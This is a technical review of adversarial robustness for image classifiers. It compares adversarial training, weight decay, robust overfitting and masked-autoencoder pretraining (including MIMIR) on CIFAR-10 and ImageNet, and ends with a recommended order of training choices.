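| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 46 million | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
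| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | 267 million | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | 267 million | yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 79 million | synthetic | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | about 365 million | synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained both of the 2024 networks. Training the larger one took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and 500 million samples, as many as in 10,000 passes through the original training set. Image generators produced seven of every eight samples, and the rest were real images. The smaller network used the same amount of computation as the 2023 network and was slightly more robust, with less than a third of the weights.

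That record still stood in 2026. In *VanillaBench*, a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, Bunzel (2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Bunzel ranks a different model, MeanSparse, first with 75.3%, but Croce and colleagues give it 73.1%, probably because a later attack found errors that AutoAttack had missed. The lower figure is the one to use.

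More computation alone will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to more than 200 training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the network and training set. Even reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Part of the missing 10% is due to flaws in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and the team used their answers to discard 727 as no longer showing the labelled object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. A panel of three researchers is small, but the finding matters for any comparison at larger perturbation budgets, where more of the images will no longer show the labelled object.

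On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, and the best entry has 78.6% clean and 59.7% robust accuracy. It is a Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million weights, pretrained on partly hidden images. A Swin-L from 2023 has almost the same results, 78.9% and 59.6%. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report that the 2023 model was trained with only three PGD steps. They measured its robust accuracy as 62.3% on 1,000 images, which differs from 59.6% by no more than the sampling error for so few images. Extra images play little part on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 models that Bunzel examined use none.

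### The price in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models with that of ordinary networks. The figures below are average losses in percentage points.

| Images and threat | Models | Loss against a similar architecture | Loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
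| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The middle column is closer to the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, since the last one also reflects advances in architecture. It is still approximate. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points. The averages also cover models going back to 2018, and the best ones lose less. The 2024 record holder is about two points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96%. That gap understates the loss from adversarial training, because the record holder was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the ordinary network did not have.

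Robust networks are also less confident. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on CIFAR-10 test images, while robust ones are 60% to 70% confident on the images they classify correctly. A system that acts only on confident predictions would need a new confidence threshold if it switched to a robust network.

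### Conditions for a fair comparison

A partial defence can look better or worse than adversarial training for reasons unrelated to either. A comparison is fair if it meets these conditions:

- The norm and budget are the same. The 2023 recipe in the table above reaches 70.7% robust accuracy when a network trains and is tested at $L_\infty$ 8/255, and 85.0% when the same architecture does so at $L_2$ 0.5.
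- The attacks are equally strong. One model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* has 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues put the usual difference for their own PGD test at only about one point, so no fixed correction turns one figure into the other.
- Clean accuracy appears beside robust accuracy. A system called MixedNUTS, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.7% and 73.7% for the record holder. Which is better depends on how often attacks occur.
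- The networks, training data and computation are similar. Extra images alone account for 8.7 points of robust accuracy between the two WideResNet-70-16 models from 2020, more than many proposed defences gain.

The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues reached 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, nominally above the leaderboard record of 73.7%. But because the network is random, they tested it with a different version of AutoAttack, and they present the leaderboard figures only as context. Their main comparison is with DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, which scored 71.3% under that version. Lee and Kim's stronger attack had already cut DiffPure to 46.8%, so beating 71.3% in this test is weak evidence of robustness.

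Croce and colleagues avoid such cases by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation at test time. Networks with weight decay or a pretrained encoder meet these conditions, but most purifiers do not.

The next table puts the partial defences beside adversarial training. Where several attacks were available, it gives the lowest accuracy.

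| Defence | Images and threat | Clean | Robust | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% | AutoAttack |
| Weight decay at 16 times its default | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 84% | 8% | Black-box attacks only |
| Regularised Jacobian | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.8% | 0.3% | AutoAttack |
| Diffusion purifier (DiffPure) | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 90.5% | 45.8% | Full gradients, few images |
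| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| Lipschitz penalty with a margin loss | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.42 | 86.7% | 54.2% | Certificate |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | AutoAttack |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 83.1% | 0.0% | AutoAttack |
| Denoising autoencoder as a filter | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 70.7% | 33.7% | AutoAttack for random defences, probably too weak |
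| Adversarial training | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | AutoAttack |

The rows for adversarial training show the best of many attempts with large budgets, so they overstate what an ordinary project would achieve. But network size and computation don't explain the main difference, because Mądry and colleagues' method, with 46 million weights and no extra images, still gives 44.0% on CIFAR-10. That is far above anything weight decay or Jacobian regularisation has reached in a strong test.

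On the 2020 leaderboard, a penalty on the curvature of the loss did much better than the other penalties. A network trained with it had 38.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.1% on clean images. This fits the argument that a small gradient protects an image only if the loss does not curve sharply upwards nearby.

The two $L_2$ rows are not directly comparable, because the 54.2% is certified, while the 85.0% comes from attacks at a slightly larger radius.

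### The case for weight decay

Galloway and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2018, writing that weight decay "appears superior" to adversarial training. They based this on the logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s and on a CIFAR-10 comparison between a four-layer convolutional network with 185,000 weights and Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet, which has about 250 times as many.

The small network with an L2 penalty ($\lambda=0.001$) was also adversarially trained. Galloway and colleagues describe training for 250 epochs, switching after the first 50 to PGD examples with the usual seven steps of 2/255 and budget of 8/255. They say they trained both small networks this way, one with weight decay and one without, and in their summary they present one small model that combines the two methods. The CIFAR-10 experiments therefore compare a small adversarially trained network with a large one,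 and include no network that relies on weight decay alone.

Under $L_\infty$ attacks, the large network was more accurate at the usual budget and at every budget up to about 40/255, beyond which the small network was more accurate. This is weak evidence in favour of the small network. The small network's accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at 16/255, and a larger budget only helps the attacker, so the curves crossed close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The attack also took 20 steps of 2/255, which can change a value by at most 40/255, so at larger budgets it could not move a value from the original image to the edge of the allowed range. At five times the usual budget, many of the altered images may also no longer show the original object.

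The pixel-swapping test is better evidence. Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pixel values, treating the three colour channels separately, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Network | Accuracy with 26% of values swapped |
|---|---|
| Small, adversarially trained, with weight decay | 63.1% |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 31.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary training | 15.4% |

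The small network did better than the large one once more than about 11% of the values had been swapped. People could still easily recognise the images, so the 31-point gap is a real difference in how well the networks classify damaged images. But the swaps were random, so this is only weak evidence of resistance to an attack. The table also shows that adversarial training doubled the WideResNet's accuracy, so its benefit carried over in part to a kind of change not used in training.

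A deliberate attack on a few pixels gave a much closer result. The attack picks the values that matter most to a target label and sets them to their extremes, up to a fixed share of the image. When Galloway and colleagues used ten source images and a limit of 1%, it succeeded in 33% of attempts on the WideResNet and 20% on the small network. With 100 source images the rates were 28.4% and 26.9%, so most of the small network's apparent advantage came from the small sample.

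The only controlled evidence on weight decay comes from the two small networks, which differ only in whether they use it. Below 16/255, the network with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate under PGD, with a maximum gain of 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without it was more accurate, though both did badly. Weight decay also helped against pixel swapping. A gain of 3 to 6 points is worth having from a measure that adds no computation, but it comes on top of adversarial training and was measured with PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

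Galloway and colleagues also cite their earlier work on shallow networks with strong L2 decay, which comes nearer to testing weight decay alone. They say these networks came closer to the adversarially trained WideResNet under $L_\infty$ attacks than the other defences that Athalye and colleagues had re-tested. Those defences were easy to outperform, because the accuracy of most had fallen to zero or near it.

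Their broader warning, that a defence tuned to one norm and one budget may have weaknesses elsewhere, has held up better than their ranking.

### Robustness outside the trained threat

Training against one norm protects partly against others, and a calculation shows why the protection is only partial. An $L_2$ change of length 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by 8/255 if it is spread evenly over 254 of the 3,072 values. Spreading it evenly over more values keeps it within the $L_\infty$ budget of a network trained at 8/255, so the training covers such changes. The change exceeds that budget when it is concentrated on fewer values, and at the extreme it moves a single value by half of its full range.

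Galloway and colleagues collected several cases on MNIST where the PGD-trained network did worse than an undefended one after simple changes: adding the same constant to every pixel, rotating the image by 20° before the attack, or flipping five random pixels.

Talluri found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robust accuracy in ten CIFAR-10 models, all trained for $L_\infty$ robustness at 8/255. Single-norm training may not explain the whole gap, because the tests included $L_\infty$ budgets of up to 0.3, almost ten times the training budget.

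On CIFAR-10, adversarial training usually improves average accuracy across many types of natural damage, but it can reduce accuracy on a particular type, such as fog. On 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, three $L_\infty$-trained models in Croce and colleagues' demonstration had between 22% and 39% accuracy, while an ordinary network had 74%. Averaged over many types of damage, the ordinary network scores 73.5%, while one large architecture scores 82.8% after $L_\infty$ training and 88.2% after $L_2$ training, though its training also used extra images. Someone worried mainly about weather or camera noise would do better to test for that directly, because $L_\infty$ robustness is a poor guide to it.

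Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one model of the pair, but the individual results show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

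The direct remedy for a weakness in another norm is to include that norm in training. If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sets of changes allowed under $m$ different norms, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k}\;\max_{r\in S_k} L(\theta,x+r,y)\Big].$$

The program attacks each image once per norm and trains on the result with the highest loss. With seven steps for each of three norms, this takes 22 pairs of passes per batch instead of eight. Picking one norm at random for each batch keeps the number at eight pairs, but the network then trains on fewer examples of each attack. Talluri's results show why such training might be needed, but not how well it works, because every model in that test was trained for a single norm.

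## Combining the partial defences with adversarial training

Both partial defences are more useful inside adversarial training than on their own. A well-chosen weight decay can raise robust accuracy by five points or more. Autoencoder pretraining gives transformers a better starting point, although its advantage shrinks as adversarial training gets longer.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, engineers usually train a network for as long as is practical, because its accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after it has fitted the training set perfectly. In adversarial training, longer training can instead reduce accuracy on new adversarial examples, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked accuracy under PGD on the test images.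 It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then fell to 48.6%, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

The table gives the peak and final robust accuracy for each data set. The $L_\infty$ budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others, and the $L_2$ budget is 0.3 for ImageNet and 0.5 for the others.

| Images | $L_\infty$, peak | $L_\infty$, final | $L_2$, peak | $L_2$, final |
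|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The peaks are slightly flattering, because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test images themselves.

Robust overfitting barely shows in clean accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best and last checkpoints of a training run and finds test images that the network still classifies correctly when unaltered but later misclassifies under attack. It attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images, which distorts the decision boundary near other images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and worse at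 larger budgets.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy instead of the last one. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues' plain PGD training matched TRADES, whose published result also came from an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last one can therefore show a gain of several points that comes only from early stopping.

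### Weight decay within adversarial training

Because adversarial training overfits so much, a penalty that limits overfitting can help more there than in ordinary training. In Zimmer and Karame's ordinary training runs, clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% across a 25-fold range of weight decay, from 0.00008 to 0.002. Much smaller changes seem to matter in adversarial training. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied the decay for DS-Net, a network that combines four kinds of building block and learns how heavily to weight each. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and attacked it with 20 steps at a budget of 0.031.

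| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.0004 | 85.0% | 49.7% |
| 0.0005 | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| 0.0006 | 84.1% | 52.7% |
| 0.0007 | 83.8% | 49.7% |

Clean and robust accuracy peak at the same setting, so choosing the best decay for robustness does not reduce clean accuracy here. The peak may be less sharp than it looks. Seven of the eight accuracies at the other four settings match multiples of 1/640 to the precision reported, as they would if Du and colleagues had tested 640 images. With that few images, chance alone could move each figure by about four points.

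A broader study, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, supports the location of the peak. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) varied one training setting at a time on CIFAR-10 and found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. With weaker decay, the network learned faster but overfitted more. Decay also does more than delay overfitting, since 0.0005 still gave better robustness than 0.0001 or 0.0002 when they cut the learning rate before overfitting began.

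One possible reason is that too little weight decay brings on robust overfitting early. With batch normalisation, weak decay lowers the effective learning rate, and robust overfitting sets in after the learning rate drops. These experiments don't test that explanation.

Rice and colleagues found that no L1 or L2 penalty on its own did better than early stopping, and that adding a penalty to early stopping helped little. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but their standard recipe already used a weight decay of 0.0005. The two results could both hold if a network needs about that much decay and gains little from more.

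Published comparisons have often ignored the weight decay setting. Of the 21 adversarial training papers that Pang and colleagues list, four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. TRADES differed from Rice and colleagues' PGD training in weight decay, in the random start of the attack and in how it ran batch normalisation during the attack. Together, these differences changed robust accuracy by about five percentage points, as much as many proposed defences gain.

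Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 are usually trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 0.0005. The best weight decay depends on the architecture. Pang and colleagues had to reduce it to 0.00005 for several activation functions other than ReLU, because networks using them performed much worse at 0.0005.

Transformers usually use AdamW instead, commonly with a weight decay of 0.05. Decay values are not interchangeable between the two recipes. At a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW with this decay shrinks the weights by 0.005% per step. In the convolutional recipe, with momentum of 0.9, the same decay would shrink them by about 5% per step and stop the network from learning.

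Weight decay does not cure catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur when the training attack has only one step. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) tested an L2 penalty, but the network still lost its robustness late in training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the training loss hardly changes during the collapse, so it gives no warning. A network using a running average of the weights, which many one-step recipes already keep, stayed robust throughout. Combining this average with a modified training method removed the collapse in all of Pan's runs.

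### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed $\lambda$ has to suit the whole of training, although the gradient of the loss and the size of the weights both change. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, recompute it at every step:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w_t\|},\qquad \bar\lambda_t=0.1\,\bar\lambda_{t-1}+0.9\,\lambda_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\big(\nabla_w L+\bar\lambda_t\,w_t\big).$$

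Here $L$ is the loss on the adversarial examples, and the second formula smooths $\lambda_t$ slightly. The rule keeps the pull of the weights towards zero at a fixed fraction of the gradient's length, 2.2% for $\lambda_{\text{awd}}=0.022$. For example, if the gradient has length 0.5 and the weights have length 10, $\lambda_t$ is 0.0011. If the weights shrink to length 5 and the gradient stays the same, $\lambda_t$ doubles to 0.0022. Ordinary decay pulls less as the weights shrink, so the adaptive rule tends to produce smaller weights. The extra computation is negligible.

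Ghiasi and colleagues tuned both kinds of decay on each data set, training with seven-step PGD at 8/255. They held out 10% of the training images and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on them. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Images | Clean, fixed decay | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed decay | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
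| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | 92.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 90.4% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

Robust accuracy rose by three to seven points on these data sets, and clean accuracy rose on all but one. On a sixth data set, FashionMNIST, robust accuracy rose by only half a point.

The fixed-decay baseline looks weak. It reached 45.2% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, while Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% with a much smaller ResNet-18 and a fixed decay of 0.0005. Their WideResNet-34-10, slightly deeper than Ghiasi and colleagues' network, reached 52.2%, which is higher than even the adaptive result. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the difference. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the rate smoothly, and Rice and colleagues found that every smooth schedule they tried reached a lower peak than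 one with a sudden drop.

Tuning the fixed decay further also narrowed its gap with adaptive decay. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 comparison with ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Adaptive decay reached 29.5% and the original fixed value 22.6%, but a better fixed value, found by a new search, reached 26.4%. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from a poorly chosen constant. Adaptive decay is worth including in a sweep, but its advantage over a well-tuned fixed decay is probably closer to three percentage points than seven.

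### Masked-autoencoder weights as a starting point

A masked autoencoder gives a classifier no useful robustness after ordinary fine-tuning, but it can still be a good starting point for adversarial training. You et al. compared their filter with two networks adversarially trained for 20 epochs with five-step PGD. The network that started from random weights reached 19.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one that started from masked-autoencoder weights reached 34.6%. Weights pretrained by denoising gave 34.8%, so the choice between masking and denoising made almost no difference.

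Twenty epochs is very short for a transformer, and You and colleagues chose it so that adversarial training would take about as long as their own defence. The pretrained network had already had 800 epochs of reconstruction. *MIMIR*, by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), reports that on four GPUs, that pretraining takes 109 hours for a ViT-B, and 300 epochs of ten-step adversarial training take 451 hours. Five-step training would then take roughly 0.8 hours per epoch, so with the same total computation, the network that started from random weights could have trained for about 130 more epochs.

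The gains from pretraining are smaller in longer runs. When Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S, a smaller transformer, for 100 epochs against a one-step attack, starting from masked-autoencoder weights raised its robust accuracy from 31.4% to 35.6%, a gain of about 4 points compared with the 15 that You and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues also cite networks pretrained with SimMIM, another masked-image method, that did about as well as networks trained from random weights. The networks and attacks differ too, so these results can't show exactly how much of the gap is due to training length, but they suggest that most of the 15-point gain comes from faster early learning and would shrink with longer training.

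On CIFAR-10, by contrast, longer adversarial training does not seem to close the gap between random and pretrained starts. Xu and colleagues' ViT-S reached only 26.2% accuracy under AutoAttack after 300 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, but 50.5% after 100 epochs from masked-autoencoder weights. Transformers are hard to train on small data sets, and pretraining seems to make up for that. A ResNet-18 can reach similar accuracy without pretraining, since Pang and colleagues' reached 48.5% from random weights.

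### Adversarial examples during pretraining

Xu and colleagues go further and put adversarial examples into the pretraining itself. Their method, also called MIMIR, treats each batch of unlabelled images as follows:

1. It hides 75% of the patches, as in an ordinary masked autoencoder, and the encoder receives only the visible ones.
2. It alters the visible patches to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. This takes a single PGD step from a random start, within a budget of 8/255.
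3. The autoencoder tries to reconstruct the clean image from the altered patches.
4. The program updates the weights to lower the reconstruction error plus a penalty on how much the features reveal about the altered input.

After 800 epochs, a classification layer replaces the decoder, and the whole classifier goes through ordinary adversarial training on the labels. The pretraining problem is

$$\min_{f,g}\sum_x\Big[\|g(f(x+r))-x\|^2+\lambda\,I\big(x+r,\,f(x+r)\big)\Big],$$

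where $r$ is the change found in step 2 and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone implementing the method should note a discrepancy in the description of step 2. The pseudocode compares the reconstruction with the altered image, but the formula and the text compare it with the clean one, which matches the purpose of the attack.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so Xu and colleagues substitute a simpler measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. For a batch of $N$ images it is

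$$\frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_xHK_zH),$$

where $K_x$ holds the similarity of every pair of altered images, $K_z$ holds the similarity of their features, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The value is large when images with similar pixels also have similar features.

The argument for the penalty is that the features can hold information about both the clean image and the perturbation. Reconstruction requires information about the clean image, so penalising the total should remove information about the perturbation. This treats the total as the sum of the two, which requires the perturbation to be independent of the image. That is reasonable for a universal perturbation, but PGD computes a different perturbation for each image, so the case for the penalty rests mainly on experiments.

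### What the pretraining adds

Xu and colleagues built up their ImageNet recipe one change at a time, using a ViT-S. They fine-tuned for 100 epochs in every row except the last.

| Pretraining | Attack used in fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGD, 1 step | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary classification | PGD, 1 step | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | PGD, 1 step | 70.0% | 35.6% |
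| Masked autoencoder with adversarial inputs | PGD, 1 step | 68.2% | 19.3% |
| Masked autoencoder with adversarial inputs | PGD, 2 steps | 70.0% | 36.9% |
| MIMIR | PGD, 1 step | 71.0% | 37.2% |
| MIMIR | PGD, 2 steps | 70.8% | 38.2% |
| MIMIR | APGD, 2 steps | 68.8% | 42.9% |
| MIMIR, 300 epochs of fine-tuning | APGD, 2 steps | 71.0% | 46.1% |

The 19.3% result is due to catastrophic overfitting, which a second attack step prevented. The information penalty adds 1.3 points when the models trained with and without it both use two steps. It also added 1.3 points under PGD in a CIFAR-10 test with a smaller transformer.

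Robust accuracy rises by 14.7 points from the first row to the last. Pretraining accounts for 5.8 of these points, and an ordinary masked autoencoder is enough to gain 4.2 of them. The other 8.9 points come from using a stronger attack and a longer schedule during fine-tuning. When computation is limited, it therefore makes sense to download ordinary masked-autoencoder weights and use the available time for adversarial training.

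The next table compares the full method with earlier ImageNet recipes, all attacked with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Fine-tuning epochs, earlier / MIMIR | Clean, earlier / MIMIR | Robust, earlier / MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 300 / 300 | 69.2% / 71.0% | 44.0% / 46.1% |
| ViT-B | 300 / 300 | 74.1% / 76.3% | 50.3% / 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 300 / 300 | 72.4% / 72.5% | 48.6% / 48.8% |
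| Swin-B | 300 / 150 | 76.2% / 76.6% | 56.2% / 55.9% |
| Swin-L | 300 / 100 | 78.9% / 78.6% | 59.6% / 59.7% |

MIMIR clearly improves the two plain vision transformers. Using three attack steps instead of two raises the ViT-S result slightly further, to 46.2%. The other three differences are far smaller than the sampling error of about 1.4 points for 5,000 images. But the Swin-L, which leads the ImageNet leaderboard, needed only a third as many epochs of fine-tuning as its predecessor, which again suggests that pretraining mostly speeds up later training.

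The improvement in the plain transformers also holds for the $L_2$ norm. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2, MIMIR raised the ViT-B's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.7%.

*AEMIM*, by Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), also adds adversarial examples to masked pretraining, but mainly to improve accuracy on clean images and on images from other sources. It keeps the usual reconstruction of clean inputs as a second task. In early trials, attacking the reconstruction error directly, as MIMIR does, caused the network to neglect that task, so AEMIM attacks the encoder's features and gives clean and adversarial inputs separate normalisation layers. Its ViT-B reached 83.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet, half a point more than an ordinary masked autoencoder. Since robustness to attacks is not its main aim, AEMIM is no substitute for MIMIR as a defence.

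### Adaptive attacks on MIMIR

Xu and colleagues designed two attacks against their own method. The first adds the information term to the loss that PGD maximises. The second ignores the labels and moves the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean image. The table gives the results for a ViT-S on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 56.3% |
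| PGD with the information term, 100 steps | 56.3% |
| Feature attack, 100 steps | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 53.2% |

The first adaptive attack is almost the same as plain PGD because it gives the information term a weight of only 0.00001, as in pretraining. With 100 steps each, their results differ by 0.03 points. A fairer test would have tried much larger weights. The feature attack is weak because a large shift in the features may not change the label. Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving the features towards those of an image from another class, which would have been more informative.

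AutoAttack is the strongest test in the table, and its results here are credible because the finished classifier is an ordinary adversarially trained network with usable gradients. Xu and colleagues also present smooth plots of the loss as evidence against gradient masking, but these plots vary the network's weights, so they don't show how the loss changes with the input pixels, which is what matters for masking.

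### An order of choices

For someone building a robust classifier, the evidence suggests making the choices in this order.

1. Fix the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge before training anything. If the classifier will use a public encoder, assume the attacker has it too. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, describe attacks built from the public encoder alone that still work after someone has fine-tuned it for a task unknown to the attacker.

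2. Start from pretrained weights if the network is a transformer, and from masked-autoencoder weights if they are available. Pretraining specially with MIMIR is worth considering for a plain ViT. A convolutional network on a small data set can start from random weights. Then train adversarially at the chosen budget, with at least two attack steps.

3. Hold out some training images and sweep the weight decay, comparing robust accuracy on the held-out images. With stochastic gradient descent, the sweep should include values close together around 0.0005, since a change of 0.0001 may matter. A three-step PGD attack is cheap enough to run after every epoch. On 1,000 held-out images, though, each accuracy is uncertain by about three points, so neighbouring settings may be impossible to rank. Holding out 5,000 halves that uncertainty. The sweep is still necessary after pretraining, because Xu and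 colleagues kept the decay at 0.05 throughout and their results do not show whether that is the best value.

4. Within each run, keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the held-out images, and compare the runs at those checkpoints. Comparing them at the last epoch would mix the effect of the decay with the effect of stopping late. A sudden drop in the learning rate followed by a few more epochs is a good schedule, because the peak usually comes soon after the drop.

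5. Test the chosen network once on images that played no part in these choices, using AutoAttack and at least one attack in a different norm. Give a baseline the same sweep, the same early stopping and the same attacks. Otherwise a few points of apparent gain may come only from a better weight decay or an earlier checkpoint.
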